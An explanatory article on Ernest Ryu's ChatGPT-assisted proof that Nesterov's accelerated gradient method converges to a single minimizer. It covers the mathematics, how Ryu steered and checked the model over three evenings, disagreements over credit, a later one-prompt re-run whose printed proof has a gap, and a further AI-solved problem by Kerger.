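# Ernest Ryu's account of proving an open problem in optimization with ChatGPT

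## The open problem and the proof

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), announced that ChatGPT had helped him answer an open question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method (NAG), a widely used algorithm for finding the lowest point of a function. The question was whether the algorithm's successive guesses settle on a single point, and the proof shows that they do. On the social network X, Ryu announced a proof for a continuous-time model of the algorithm on 21 October and one for the algorithm itself on 24 October. Within days, he and Uijeong Jang, a mathematician in the same department, wrote up both proofs in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025). Ryu used GPT-5 Pro, and OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) puts the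 work at about twelve hours over three days.

### The algorithm

The problem concerns convex functions. A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. A bowl and a valley with a flat floor are both convex. If no nearby point is lower than a given point on the graph of a convex function, no point anywhere on the graph is lower. A minimizer is a point where f takes its lowest value. A convex function can have many minimizers, such as all the points on the floor of the flat valley.

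The oldest way to find a minimizer is gradient descent, which goes back to Cauchy. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so the method steps the other way, again and again:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (1/L)∇f(xₖ)

Here L is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change from place to place (a function with such a limit is "smooth"). In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a faster scheme, which keeps two sequences of points:

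xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/L)∇f(yₖ)

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

Both sequences start at the same point, with t₀ = 1 and tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2. The first line is an ordinary gradient step, taken from y. The second line carries on a bit further in the direction of the last move, and this is the momentum. The fraction in front of that extra push creeps up towards 1, roughly as 1 − 3/k. (The 3 will come back.)

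*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, gives guarantees for both gradient descent and NAG. If the starting point is at distance R from a minimizer, after k steps the function value is at most 2LR²/(k + 4) above the minimum with gradient descent and at most 2LR²/(k + 1)² above it with NAG. To guarantee a gap of at most one millionth of LR², gradient descent needs about two million steps and NAG about 1,400. No method that uses only function values and gradients can improve on NAG's guarantee by more than a constant factor.

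### Heights and places

Those guarantees concern the values of f. Point convergence means that the points xₖ approach one particular minimizer and stay near it. If f has only one minimizer, convergence of the values implies point convergence, because a convex function in finitely many dimensions is nearly minimal only near its minimizer. This no longer follows when the minimizers form a flat floor. Since f has the same value everywhere on the floor, the points could drift back and forth along it forever while the values converged.

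Gradient descent never does this, because none of its steps takes it farther from any minimizer. NAG has no such protection, since momentum makes it overshoot. In a small two-dimensional test by Gasnikov and colleagues, NAG first brought the relative error below 10⁻⁸ at step 107, then bounced out again, and stayed below that level for good only from step 381. Gradient descent got there at step 149 and never left. (NAG was running with a deliberately cautious step size, so this is an illustration of overshooting and no fair race.)

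Momentum can also change which minimizer the algorithm converges to. Bauschke and Moursi (2026) give an example in *Understanding FISTA's weak convergence*, using FISTA, which extends NAG to functions with a second, possibly non-smooth part. The task is to find a point on the line x + y = 1 with neither coordinate negative, so every point on the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is a solution. Starting from (5, 0), the method without momentum converges to (1, 0), an end of the segment, while FISTA converges to about (0.4829, 0.5171), near the middle. Before October 2025, nobody had proved that the standard version of FISTA would converge to any point on such a segment.

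### A ball under fading friction

NAG's update formulas are awkward to reason about, so much of the theory works with a continuous-time model that Weijie Su, Stephen Boyd and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2014. Shrink the steps towards zero and the points trace out a smooth path X(t) that obeys

X'' + (3/t)X' + ∇f(X) = 0

This is the Nesterov ODE (ordinary differential equation). Its solution moves like a ball released from rest in the landscape f. The slope pushes the ball downhill, and friction of strength 3/t slows it down. The friction fades over time, so the ball rolls much more freely later on. Replacing the 3 with a general number r, the damping parameter, gives a family of such equations, and r = 3 corresponds to NAG.

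A valley that Jang and Ryu use makes a good test case. In one dimension, f is zero between −1 and 1 and rises as a parabola on either side. Suppose the ball comes off the left-hand wall onto the floor at time 10 with speed 0.1. The floor is flat, so only friction acts on the ball, and its speed at time t is 0.1 × (10/t)^r.

With r = 3, the ball's speed falls as 1/t³. By time t it has travelled 0.5(1 − 100/t²), which is always less than 0.5, so it slows down as it approaches −0.5, well inside the floor.

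With r = 1/2 the friction is weaker, and the distance covered by time t is 0.2(√(10t) − 10). This distance reaches 2, the full width of the floor, at t = 40. The ball leaves the floor at speed 0.05, climbs the right-hand wall, rolls back and crosses again, and keeps doing this forever. Friction gradually drains its energy, so its height tends to the minimum, but its position never settles. A guarantee about height alone cannot rule this out.

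The r = 3 half of the example is not a proof. A ball entering ten times as fast would need a floor 5 units long to stop, so here it would hit the far wall and come back, and a proof would have to show that this eventually ends. People had already shown this in one dimension. In more dimensions a ball can also circle around, and Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025) recount in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* that the r = 3 case had been proved there only under restrictive assumptions on f. They date the conjecture to Hedy Attouch and co-authors, about a decade earlier. The "40-year-old" in OpenAI's description refers to the age of the algorithm.

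### Why the old method stopped at 3

Attouch and co-authors and, separately, Ramzi May had already proved point convergence for r above 3. Their approach shows what had prevented a proof at r = 3.

The main tool is an energy function, a quantity that never increases along the ball's path. Pick any minimizer z and set

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − min f) + ½‖tX' + (r − 1)(X − z)‖²

Differentiating E_z, using the ODE to replace X'', and applying convexity show that E_z falls at a rate of at least (r − 3) · t(f(X) − min f). Since E_z starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, its total fall is finite. For r above 3, the integral of t(f(X) − min f) over all time is therefore finite, which in turn implies that the integral of t‖X'‖² is finite. A further argument uses both facts to show that the ball's distance to each minimizer converges to a limit, so the ball can settle at only one point.

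When r = 3, the factor (r − 3) is zero, so the inequality implies only that E_z does not increase. It no longer bounds the integrals.

Jang and Ryu conjectured that no cleverer bound exists, because the integrals may be infinite at r = 3, and Boţ and colleagues had similar doubts. Ryu (2026) confirmed this in *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer*, which gives a convex function on the plane, shaped near its lowest point almost like the tip of a cone, on which both integrals diverge. The ball keeps a little sideways motion and swings around the minimizer on its way in. Its height stays above a constant times 1/(t² log t), which is just large enough to make the first integral diverge. The ball still converges, but its path has infinite length. So no one could have proved point convergence at r = 3 by showing that these integrals are finite. An internal OpenAI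 model produced all the proofs in the 2026 paper.

### The proof for r = 3

The new proof keeps the old energy function and drops the integrals. At r = 3 the function is

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − min f) + ½‖tX' + 2(X − z)‖²

and its derivative is 2t(f(X) − min f − ⟨∇f(X), X − z⟩), where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Convexity makes the expression in parentheses zero or negative: a convex function lies above its tangents, so the tangent at X, followed out to z, cannot come out higher than min f. Hence E_z never increases. It cannot go below zero either, so it converges to some finite limit. This holds for every minimizer z, and it was all known before 2025.

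The first term of E_z never exceeds the starting value E_z(0), so the ball's height above the minimum shrinks at least as fast as a constant over t². The derivative of t²(X − z) is t times the vector inside the norm, and that vector is never longer than √(2E_z(0)), which equals 2‖X(0) − z‖. Integrating and dividing by t² gives ‖X(t) − z‖ ≤ ‖X(0) − z‖, so the ball never gets farther from any minimizer than it was at the start.

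A path that stays in a bounded region must have at least one cluster point, meaning a point it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. Because the heights converge to the minimum, every cluster point is a minimizer. If there is only one cluster point, the path converges to it and the proof is complete. The path fails to converge if it keeps moving back and forth between two cluster points, as the ball with r = 1/2 does.

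So suppose that a and b are both cluster points. Write h_a for ‖X − a‖², the squared distance from the ball to a, and h_b likewise. Expanding the square in the energy function gives

E_a(t) = t²(f(X) − min f) + ½t²‖X'‖² + t·h_a' + 2h_a

The first two terms do not involve a at all. They are the same in E_b, and when one energy function is subtracted from the other, they cancel. With D = h_a − h_b and H = E_a − E_b, what remains is

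t·D' + 2D = H(t)

This subtraction is the key step because it removes exactly the terms that the older approach had to control with its two integrals. It also eliminates the function f, about which we know almost nothing, from the left-hand side, leaving a linear equation of the kind taught in a first course on differential equations. On the right-hand side, H converges to some number H∞ because E_a and E_b each converge.

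To solve the equation, multiply by t. The left side becomes the derivative of t²D, so integrating from some time t₀ gives

D(t) = (t₀²/t²)·D(t₀) + (1/t²)∫ s·H(s) ds

with the integral running from t₀ to t. The first term fades to zero. The second is essentially a weighted average of H/2 that gives late times the most weight, so it tends to H∞/2. Therefore D(t) has a limit.

When the ball comes close to a, h_a is nearly zero and h_b is nearly ‖a − b‖², so D is close to −‖a − b‖². When the ball comes close to b, D is close to +‖a − b‖². But D has only one limit, so these two numbers must be equal, which means ‖a − b‖ = 0 and the two cluster points are the same.

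The difference between the squared distances from X to two minimizers, a and b, depends only on where X lies along the direction from a to b, because the ‖X‖² terms cancel. With the older method, people tried to show that the distance from X to every minimizer converges. The new proof shows only that X's position along the direction from a to b converges, which is enough to keep X from endlessly moving back and forth between them.

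We can check the arithmetic on the flat valley. The equation holds for any two minimizers, so we can use a = −1 and b = 1, which gives D = (X + 1)² − (X − 1)² = 4X. After time 10, the ball with r = 3 is at X = −0.5 − 50/t² and has speed 100/t³, so t·D' + 2D = 400/t² − 4 − 400/t² = −4. By the proof, D tends to −2, so X tends to −0.5, which is where the ball stopped.

When r is below 3, the energy function needs an extra factor to keep it from growing, and the argument no longer works. In the first version of the paper, the authors claimed results for this range that they later withdrew.

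### Back to the algorithm

The discrete-time proof follows the same path. NAG has a third sequence, zₖ₊₁ = (1 − tₖ)xₖ + tₖxₖ₊₁, and Nesterov's original analysis already showed that for each minimizer a, the energy tₖ₋₁²(f(xₖ) − min f) + (L/2)‖zₖ − a‖² never increases. The zₖ are therefore bounded, and so are the xₖ, because each xₖ₊₁ is a weighted average of xₖ and zₖ₊₁. Subtracting the energy for b from the energy for a cancels the function values again. With Dₖ = ‖xₖ − a‖² − ‖xₖ − b‖², this shows that Dₖ₊₁ + (tₖ − 1)(Dₖ₊₁ − Dₖ) converges, which matches the differential equation with a difference in place of the derivative. Instead of integrating, Jang and Ryu use an existing lemma by Boţ and other co-authors, by which Dₖ itself must converge if the sum of 1/(tₖ − 1) is infinite. The sum is infinite because tₖ − 1 is at most k and the harmonic series diverges. The condition is needed, since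 Bauschke and Moursi give an example with the multiplier k² in which the combination is zero at every step but the sequence converges to about 0.272. The two-cluster-point argument then shows, as before, that the xₖ converge, and the yₖ converge to the same limit because their gap to the xₖ shrinks like 1/tₖ. The same approach works for the optimized gradient method, a 2016 refinement of NAG by Donghwan Kim and Jeffrey Fessler whose worst-case guarantee is better by a factor of two. Its version of the equation has one extra term, which tends to zero.

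Boţ and colleagues saw the post of 21 October, worked out the discrete case independently using the same subtraction, and sent Ryu their manuscript on 24 October. Their version also covers FISTA and infinite-dimensional spaces. In those spaces they prove a weaker kind of convergence, in which each coordinate of the points settles but the distance to the limit need not shrink to zero. In *Strong Convergence of FISTA for Affinely Constrained Convex Quadratic Minimization*, Bartz, Bauschke and colleagues (2026) credit both teams with the result and prove the stronger kind of convergence for quadratic functions.

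## Ryu's description of the three evenings

Almost everything known about how Ryu found the proof comes from Ryu himself. He first told the story in posts on X between 21 and 24 October 2025, and Jang and Ryu included a short description when they wrote up the result a few days later. OpenAI's feature of 24 November 2025 retold the work in detail and quoted him throughout. On 2 February 2026, OpenAI published a shorter article, *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026), on its education site, OpenAI Academy. Ryu also told the story in OpenAI's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* in spring 2026.

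Ryu wrote the posts and the paper before he joined OpenAI, but he was an employee by the time of the Academy article and the podcast. In October 2025 he was a professor at UCLA, and the November feature still describes him as one. By 2 February 2026 he had joined OpenAI's synthetic data team (synthetic data is training material that a computer generates), where his main task is to improve the model's mathematics. OpenAI's podcast listing describes both guests, Ryu and Sébastien Bubeck, as company researchers.

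### Choosing a problem

Ryu had been testing ChatGPT on small practical puzzles since 2023. He asked it to find a meeting time for people in different time zones, or to settle the costs of a camping trip where several people had paid for different things. A harder puzzle was scheduling a baseball season, where some rules are absolute (no team can play two games at once) and others are flexible (rest days for travel). The early models dropped constraints and failed on the larger schedules. He recalls that ChatGPT still could not reliably do the simpler tasks in early 2025.

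That summer an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, and scheduling problems that earlier models could not solve became routine. Ryu started using ChatGPT in his everyday work. While writing lectures, he would ask it to prove results that he knew were true but whose proofs he could not recall.

Unlike research problems, olympiad problems have short solutions that somebody already knows. People were arguing online about whether ChatGPT could do more than solve these. Ryu says on the OpenAI podcast that he wanted to decide for himself, so he tried ChatGPT on a problem from his own field.

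He looked for a question that had been open long enough for others to have attempted it, but simple enough that it might have a short proof. He suspected that the question about NAG had such a proof and that people had just not found it. He knew the problem well from trying it himself years earlier. On the podcast he says his failed efforts without AI took more than 40 hours. He started with the continuous-time equation because it was more tractable than the algorithm.

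Ryu's guess about the problem was right, since the new part of the proof fits on about a page. This also means he gave the model a favourable test, because he would not have chosen to spend three evenings on an equally open problem that needed fifty pages of new theory.

### Eight to midnight

Ryu's son went to bed at eight, and Ryu tries not to stay up past midnight, which left him four hours each evening. He worked for three consecutive evenings. The twelve-hour figure comes from multiplying four hours by three evenings, not from timing the work.

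In OpenAI's Academy article, the three evenings come before Ryu's first public announcement, on 21 October. The twelve hours therefore cover the search for the continuous-time proof at r = 3, but not the work on the algorithm itself, which he announced on 24 October, or the writing of the paper.

Ryu began by asking ChatGPT to solve the continuous-time problem outright. It returned a proof with a calculation mistake. He corrected the mistake, kept the intermediate steps that were sound, and asked again.

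The rest of the work followed the same loop. Ryu asked a question or requested a technique, and the model replied with a mathematical argument, which he read and judged. If he thought it was a dead end, he dropped it and pushed the model towards something else, preferring approaches that felt new to him. If it contained an idea, even a half-right one, he reduced the idea to its essentials and asked the model to develop it. He added every step that passed his checks to a prompt that grew over the evenings.

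This growing prompt let Ryu give the correct facts to a new chat and leave out the failed attempts. A single chat can hold only roughly fifty pages of a mathematics paper, by the estimate on the podcast, and a new chat would not have contained the steps already established. None of his accounts lists what the prompt contained, but the facts already known about the r = 3 case would have been natural to include. Ryu kept track of the failed attempts mostly in his head. He compares the process to running through a maze, opening doors onto empty rooms and remembering which ones they were.

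Ryu was struck by how odd some of the suggestions were. According to OpenAI's feature, the model was good at using existing mathematical tools, including some from neighbouring fields that he might not have come across, but it did not invent new ones. The finished proof fits that description, since its ingredients were all known and only their combination was new.

### How often the model was wrong

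Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of the arguments ChatGPT generated on the continuous-time problem were incorrect. They do not say how many arguments there were, and the percentage depends on what counts as an argument.

Some of the incorrect output was still useful. The first proof was incorrect, but Ryu kept parts of it, and Jang and Ryu describe following up new ideas whether they were correct or only partly so. If the November feature is right about the third night, the suggestion that led to the proof was itself wrong as the model gave it, so it would belong among the 80%.

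Ryu could tolerate a high error rate because he could spot most failures quickly. OpenAI reports that he went through nearly a dozen approaches, which is about one an hour over twelve hours. In ordinary research, it can take days to establish that an approach leads nowhere. Someone without his training would have had no good way to tell the one in five arguments that were correct from the rest, since the wrong ones often looked plausible.

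Ryu found it better to check an argument by pasting it into a new chat than by asking in the chat that had produced it. The new chat didn't include the earlier conversation or its accumulated mistakes. He used this check as a filter and still went through the details by hand. He told OpenAI that he had to watch the calculations closely, but that this was much faster than doing them himself.

The speedup is hard to measure, but OpenAI's Academy article gives Ryu's estimate that ChatGPT let him work 3 to 10 times as fast. If that is right, his twelve hours were equivalent to 36 to 120 hours of unaided work, or nine to thirty of his evenings. This roughly agrees with his other estimates of "weeks" in the November feature and "maybe a month" on the podcast.

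All of these are recollections. Nobody timed the sessions or ran the same search without the model. The low end of the range is also hard to reconcile with the more than 40 hours Ryu had already spent on the problem without finding a proof. Those hours may also have taught him which approaches to distrust, in which case the twelve hours would be too low a figure for someone new to the problem.

Ryu has also given a quite different answer about how long he would have needed alone. He told OpenAI that he would never have put in those weeks, because he would have given up after three days of trying hard and moved on to another problem. The steady supply of new ideas kept him working. On this view, the model mainly affected his patience, and a ratio of speeds does not capture that, because without the model he would not have found a proof.

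### The third night

On the third evening, the model produced something that Ryu said "looked different". OpenAI calls it a small but meaningful leap in the Academy article, and the November feature describes it as a way of restructuring the equations that govern NAG. Neither account gives the formula. In the finished proof, the step that best fits both descriptions is subtracting one energy function from another. This step is small, changes the form of the problem, and makes the rest easy.

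Ryu says he "more than triple-checked" the argument. He also asked ChatGPT to check it, and he had a student verify it before he posted anything. He says on the podcast that he could have written a paper first, but that would have been less fun. The posts drew so much attention that he and Jang quickly released the paper as a record of the proofs and promised a fuller discussion of earlier work in a later version.

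Posting early meant that any mistake would be very public, but it also let specialists start testing the argument at once. Within three days, Boţ and colleagues had built on it.

Going from the equation to the algorithm took much less back and forth. Jang and Ryu write that their prompt contained the finished continuous-time proof in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset papers, followed by the statement of the new theorem. They asked ChatGPT to prove the new theorem using the ideas in the supplied proof. According to the Academy article, a single prompt of this kind was enough.

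This is a less impressive feat than the first, since the prompt contained the hard idea, and Boţ and colleagues managed the same translation on their own.

Jang and Ryu used the same method for the Nesterov ODE with damping between 1 and 3, with less success. They obtained a convergence result but later withdrew it, and even before then they had not been able to show in general that the path stays bounded. They asked ChatGPT for a proof of boundedness and suggested several approaches, but none of its attempts was valid. They did not conclude from this failure alone that the problem was hard, so they also went over it by hand in case they had overlooked something simple. In the end they left it open.

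### Who did what

Jang and Ryu write in the paper that they threw out incorrect arguments, assembled the facts that held up into a consistent set, picked the promising lines and decided when an approach was exhausted. They write that ChatGPT's role was to generate candidate arguments, speed up the search (especially by ruling things out quickly), and "ultimately produce the final proof argument".

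Ryu describes his role similarly on the OpenAI podcast. He "played the role of the verifier", corrected the model's mistakes, and tried to steer the conversation towards approaches he felt were novel. He also chose the problem.

Jang's contribution is less clear. The paper uses "we" throughout, including when it describes the prompting. In the OpenAI accounts, Ryu works alone at night and Jang is not named. The Academy article mentions only an unnamed student who checked the proof.

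The accounts disagree most sharply about the decisive step. In the paper, ChatGPT produces the final argument. OpenAI gives its own model less credit in the November feature, writing that the pivotal suggestion was "not correct as written". According to the feature, Ryu recognized that something in its structure mattered, developed it more rigorously on his own, and then asked the model targeted questions to test whether a proof along these lines would work. GPT-5 produced several of the key steps but "could not assemble them into a complete proof on its own", and Ryu wrote out the final proof himself.

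The two later accounts are closer to the paper. In the Academy article, Ryu guides the model "to the point where it cracked the problem". He says little about that moment on the podcast, only that after a while there was a proof and he checked it. But he presents the episode as an early case of AI solving an open problem.

The difference between the two accounts may be partly a matter of wording. If Ryu repaired the idea, asked the right questions, and then got a complete argument back, he and Jang could fairly write that ChatGPT had produced the final argument, and OpenAI could fairly write that the model had not managed it on its own. But wording does not explain why Ryu does some of the mathematics between the flawed suggestion and the working proof in the feature, while the paper's list of human contributions includes only selecting and organizing what the model had produced.

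Ryu's later job at OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, because the claim that ChatGPT produced the final argument was already in the paper in October, when he was still at UCLA. The more modest version comes from OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a bold one, and that is a reason to take it seriously. However, the paper is the earlier account and both authors put their names to it, whereas the feature's passage about the flawed suggestion is OpenAI's paraphrase, not a quotation from Ryu.

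The chats from the third evening could settle the question. Ryu shared chat logs with his posts on X, but the paper and the three OpenAI accounts do not reproduce the exchange in which the key idea appeared. The log in the revised paper's appendix comes from a later re-run, in which the model found a complete proof from one prompt, so it cannot show what happened in October. In all the versions, the model came up with the idea and Ryu saw it was worth keeping, but it is unclear who turned it into a correct proof.

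### Why ChatGPT is not an author

The paper has two authors, both human. Its subtitle calls the result an AI-assisted proof, the abstract credits ChatGPT by name, and a separate section describes how the authors used it. Ryu told OpenAI that he had thought hard about credit and decided that he had used the model as a tool.

He also wanted the paper to persuade traditional mathematicians that such models were worth their time, and he thought it would do this better if it followed the conventions they were used to. For the same reason, he rewrote the argument in the ordinary style of the field and sent the paper through normal peer review, which OpenAI estimates takes around 12 to 18 months.

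## Whether the model could have done it alone

Ryu steered the model for three evenings to get the proof for r = 3. Soon after he announced it, the same model produced a proof from a one-paragraph prompt. James R. Lee, who appears as an OpenAI researcher in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), sent the prompt to Jang and Ryu, who tried it on GPT-5 Pro before the end of October 2025. They judged the model's third attempt correct and included it as an appendix in the revised version of their paper.

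### Lee's prompt

The prompt gives the Nesterov ODE with its starting conditions and instructs the model to show, without web search, that X(t) converges to a minimizer. It adds that the path should have only one cluster point even if f has many minimizers, and ends with a suggestion to take pairs of possible cluster points, a and b, and analyse what happens along the path.

The proof could not have been in GPT-5 Pro's training data, because Ryu had used the same model to find it. The printed answer does not look like a copy either, because it uses a different energy function from the paper's and ends differently.

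Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. A model that succeeds one time in ten would get at least one success in three attempts 27% of the time. A model that succeeds two times in three would fail twice in a row 11% of the time. Jang and Ryu also knew a proof by the time they decided which attempt was the good one.

They consider only the last sentence of the prompt a possible hint, and a mild one. It is mathematically mild because taking two cluster points and showing that they are equal is a standard way to prove that there is only one. The proof of Opial's lemma uses the same comparison, but specialists usually apply the lemma without repeating its proof. The lemma requires the distance from the path to every minimizer to have a limit, and nobody could prove that directly at r = 3. Working with the two points directly requires less, and Boţ and colleagues do the same in their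 own proof. So the hint pointed the model away from the requirement that earlier attempts could not meet.

The rest of the prompt helps too. It presents convergence as a fact to prove, whereas anyone facing the open question had to allow for a counterexample. It was also written after the announcement, when everyone could see which idea had worked. Jang and Ryu don't report the obvious control, which would be to run the prompt many times with and without its last sentence.

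### Newer models and the discrete-time problem

By January 2026, when the revised version appeared, OpenAI no longer offered GPT-5 Pro to the public, so outsiders could not repeat the test. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, searched the web when given the same problem and found the paper. When Jang and Ryu told it not to search, it solved the problem again. They point out that without access to OpenAI's training data, they cannot tell whether the model had already learned the published solution.

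The models did worse on the algorithm itself. GPT-5 and later versions failed when asked to prove point convergence of NAG directly in discrete time. The paper also contains the discrete-time proof, so this failure is some evidence that the later models were not just reciting the paper. The evidence is weak because Jang and Ryu do not specify which later versions they tried or how often.

The failure also shows how much Ryu's choice of starting point mattered. Given Lee's paragraph, GPT-5 Pro could find the key idea for the differential equation, and given a finished proof for the equation, it could produce a proof for the algorithm, but it could not go directly from the paragraph to the algorithm's proof. Ryu had supplied the intermediate step by starting with the equation. Working in continuous time first is an established practice in the field, and Jang and Ryu give it a large part of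 the credit. They are unsure whether anyone would have found the solution without it.

### A gap in the printed proof

How well GPT-5 Pro did with Lee's prompt depends on whether the printed proof is correct. On a close reading, the idea behind the proof works, but the proof as written has a gap.

The model began with the quantity

M(t) = X + (t/2)X'

This is the point where the ball would roll to a stop if the ground were level from then on. In the flat valley with r = 3, for example, M equals −0.5 from the moment the ball reaches the floor, and −0.5 is where the ball ends up. For each minimizer z, the model then defined a new energy function,

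F_z(t) = t²(f(X) − min f) + ‖M − z‖² + (t²/4)‖X'‖² − ∫ s(f(X) − min f) ds

with the integral running from some time t₀ to t. It showed, correctly, that F_z falls at a rate of at least t‖X'‖². Next it asserted that F_z is bounded below, and concluded that F_z converges and that the integral of t‖X'‖² over all time is finite.

The first three terms of F_z cannot be negative, but the integral is subtracted, so F_z may fall without limit if the integral grows without limit. The model never ruled this out. The known bound on the ball's height, a constant over t², is too weak, because a height of exactly that size would make the integral grow like log t. To close the gap this way, the model would have had to prove that the integral is finite. That is one of the two estimates the older method relied on, and Jang and Ryu write that existing techniques cannot establish it at r = 3.

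The assertion is false in general. For the function that Ryu published in April 2026, the integral of t‖X'‖² is infinite. F_z falls at least as fast as that integral grows, so F_z goes to minus infinity. The gradient of this function changes too abruptly near the minimizer to satisfy the smoothness condition for NAG, so the example does not settle what happens for smooth functions. But GPT-5 Pro wrote that its argument needed only convexity and a twice continuously differentiable solution, and Ryu's example has both.

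The model relied on the bad step twice. It needed F_a and F_b to converge so that their difference would converge. It also needed the integral of t‖X'‖² to be finite so that it could find late times when the ball is close to a and tX' is close to zero, which makes M nearly equal to X, and likewise for b. (There is a smaller slip here. The model claimed that the times when t‖X'‖ exceeds a given threshold have finite total length, but its estimate would only make their length finite when weighted by 1/t.)

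A few lines repair the proof. In F_a − F_b the troublesome integral cancels, and what remains is exactly half of E_a − E_b, the difference between the classical energy functions. Those do converge, so ⟨M, b − a⟩ has a limit. The product rule gives

(t²⟨X, b − a⟩)' = 2t⟨M, b − a⟩

Integrating this, as in the proof for r = 3, shows that ⟨X, b − a⟩ tends to the same limit. Since the ball keeps returning to both a and b, that limit equals both ⟨a, b − a⟩ and ⟨b, b − a⟩, so a = b. The repair doesn't need the integrals or the moments of low speed, and it is essentially the proof in the body of the paper.

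Given one paragraph, GPT-5 Pro found the decisive subtraction, but its argument relied on the estimate that specialists had been unable to prove. By a strict standard, then, the printed reply is not a one-shot proof. A reader who knew the classical energy function could fix it quickly once they noticed the error. But Jang and Ryu presented the reply as correct, and they admit to missing another of the model's errors elsewhere.

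### How hard the problem was

In a thread on X in August 2025, Ryu divided the work of proving an inequality into two parts, choosing the ingredient inequalities and combining them. He said then that GPT-5 was no better than human experts. Two months later, he used it to solve a problem that he and other experts had failed to solve.

The NAG proof does not divide neatly in this way. Its ingredients were already known, and the calculation after the subtraction is routine. People had missed the idea of writing the same energy function for two minimizers and comparing the two functions. Finding that idea is closer to choosing ingredients than to calculating, and Lee's hint contains half of it.

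Jang and Ryu call the continuous-time proof quite simple in hindsight and think that people could have found it without AI. They also say the subtraction was not obvious, since Ryu and several other researchers had looked for a proof and not seen it. Both can be true because researchers had a method that worked for every r above 3, so it was natural to keep trying to extend it to r = 3, and a short argument in another direction could go unnoticed for years. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, about a later OpenAI proof, describes perceived difficulty as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a problem looks hard because good people have failed at it, others have less reason to try simple ideas. A model that will try a dozen approaches on request can be useful even if it is no better than an expert at any one of them.

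### The human comparison

The closest thing to a human baseline is the paper by Boţ and colleagues, which also covers FISTA and infinite-dimensional spaces. But both teams acknowledge that it built on Ryu's post of 21 October, so it is a baseline only for the second half of the work, the step from the equation to the algorithm.

People did well on that half. Jang and Ryu are confident that they could have made the same step without AI in one or two days. Boţ and colleagues describe the discrete-time argument that Ryu first posted on X as "unnecessarily convoluted". The version in Jang and Ryu's paper is much simpler because it uses an existing lemma that Boţ and colleagues had pointed out to them. ChatGPT was not faster either, since Boţ and colleagues say they submitted the first version of their paper before Ryu posted a proof for the algorithm.

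For the first half there is no comparable group. There is only a record of failed attempts, Ryu's own among them.

A common objection to accounts like this one is that when an expert works with a model for long enough, nobody can tell which of them was directing the work. This applies to the October sessions, where any of Ryu's decisions about what to try, keep or drop could have made the difference. The re-run weakens the objection because the model got a paragraph of guidance instead of twelve hours of it. The objection still has some force, though, because that paragraph included some of what people had learned from those hours.

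One response is to measure what a person and a model can do together instead of dividing the credit between them. This suits the October 2025 work well, because Ryu had failed alone and the model alone could not reliably tell its good arguments from its bad ones, but together they succeeded in three evenings. But the result then depends on the person. Measuring Ryu with GPT-5 Pro, on a problem he had picked from his own field, gives little idea of what a less experienced user would have achieved with the same model.

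### Nine months later

Human steering decreased quickly after that. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, with what it called limited human supervision. Its staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI thought at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. It had at first thought the same of a sixth, for problem 2, but changed its mind after outside experts examined the proof.

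*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 that is closer to Ryu's. Phillip Kerger, who works in operations research at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro on another open problem about convex functions and writes that the model, not he, solved it.

Suppose an algorithm can get the exact value of a convex function at any point in a d-dimensional ball, but not the gradient. The question is how many evaluations it needs, in the worst case, to get within about 1/√d of the minimum. A method that Vladimir Protasov published in 1996 needs about d², ignoring logarithmic factors. The best lower bound was only about d, and it came from the easier setting in which the algorithm also gets the gradient. For d = 1,000, those figures are about a million and a thousand evaluations. The new theorem raises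 the lower bound to a constant times d²/log(d + 1), so Protasov's method is close to the best possible.

The proof uses an opponent who answers the algorithm's questions without having settled on a function. Each candidate function is the maximum of d/2 linear functions whose slopes are partly undecided. The opponent keeps track of every choice of slopes that fits the answers so far, and answers so that each question rules out as little as possible. If the algorithm stops too early, two candidates remain that fit all the answers but have minimizers more than 1/600 apart, in a ball of radius 1. Since the algorithm gets the same answers for both candidates, it must return the same point, and that point is not good enough for at least one of them.

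GPT-5.6 Sol Pro produced its first proof after 148 minutes, from one prompt. That proof covered only a much finer accuracy, about 1/d³. Kerger then gave the model that proof and a similar prompt, and after another 230 minutes it had extended the result to 1/√d.

The prompt runs to many pages, far longer than Lee's, and is modelled on one that OpenAI used for its own proof of a graph theory conjecture. It tells the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel, to have some of them look for flaws in the others' proofs, and not to stop at a partial result. An expert quoted by Scientific American describes most of OpenAI's original prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the effort.

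Kerger's prompt also contains mathematical help. It lists broad approaches, including opponents of this kind and maxima of linear functions, both of which the final proof uses. But they appear among many alternatives that didn't work, and the prompt leaves the answer open, so the model had to work out whether to look for a better algorithm or a better lower bound, whereas Lee had told GPT-5 Pro what to prove. Kerger wrote online that the earlier GPT-5.5 Pro had made no progress when told to use maxima of linear functions, but that prompt was much less detailed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the better model from that of the better prompt.

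The problem may also have been ready to be solved. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) covers algorithms that make random choices, which Kerger's construction does not. It describes the two works as independent and concurrent.

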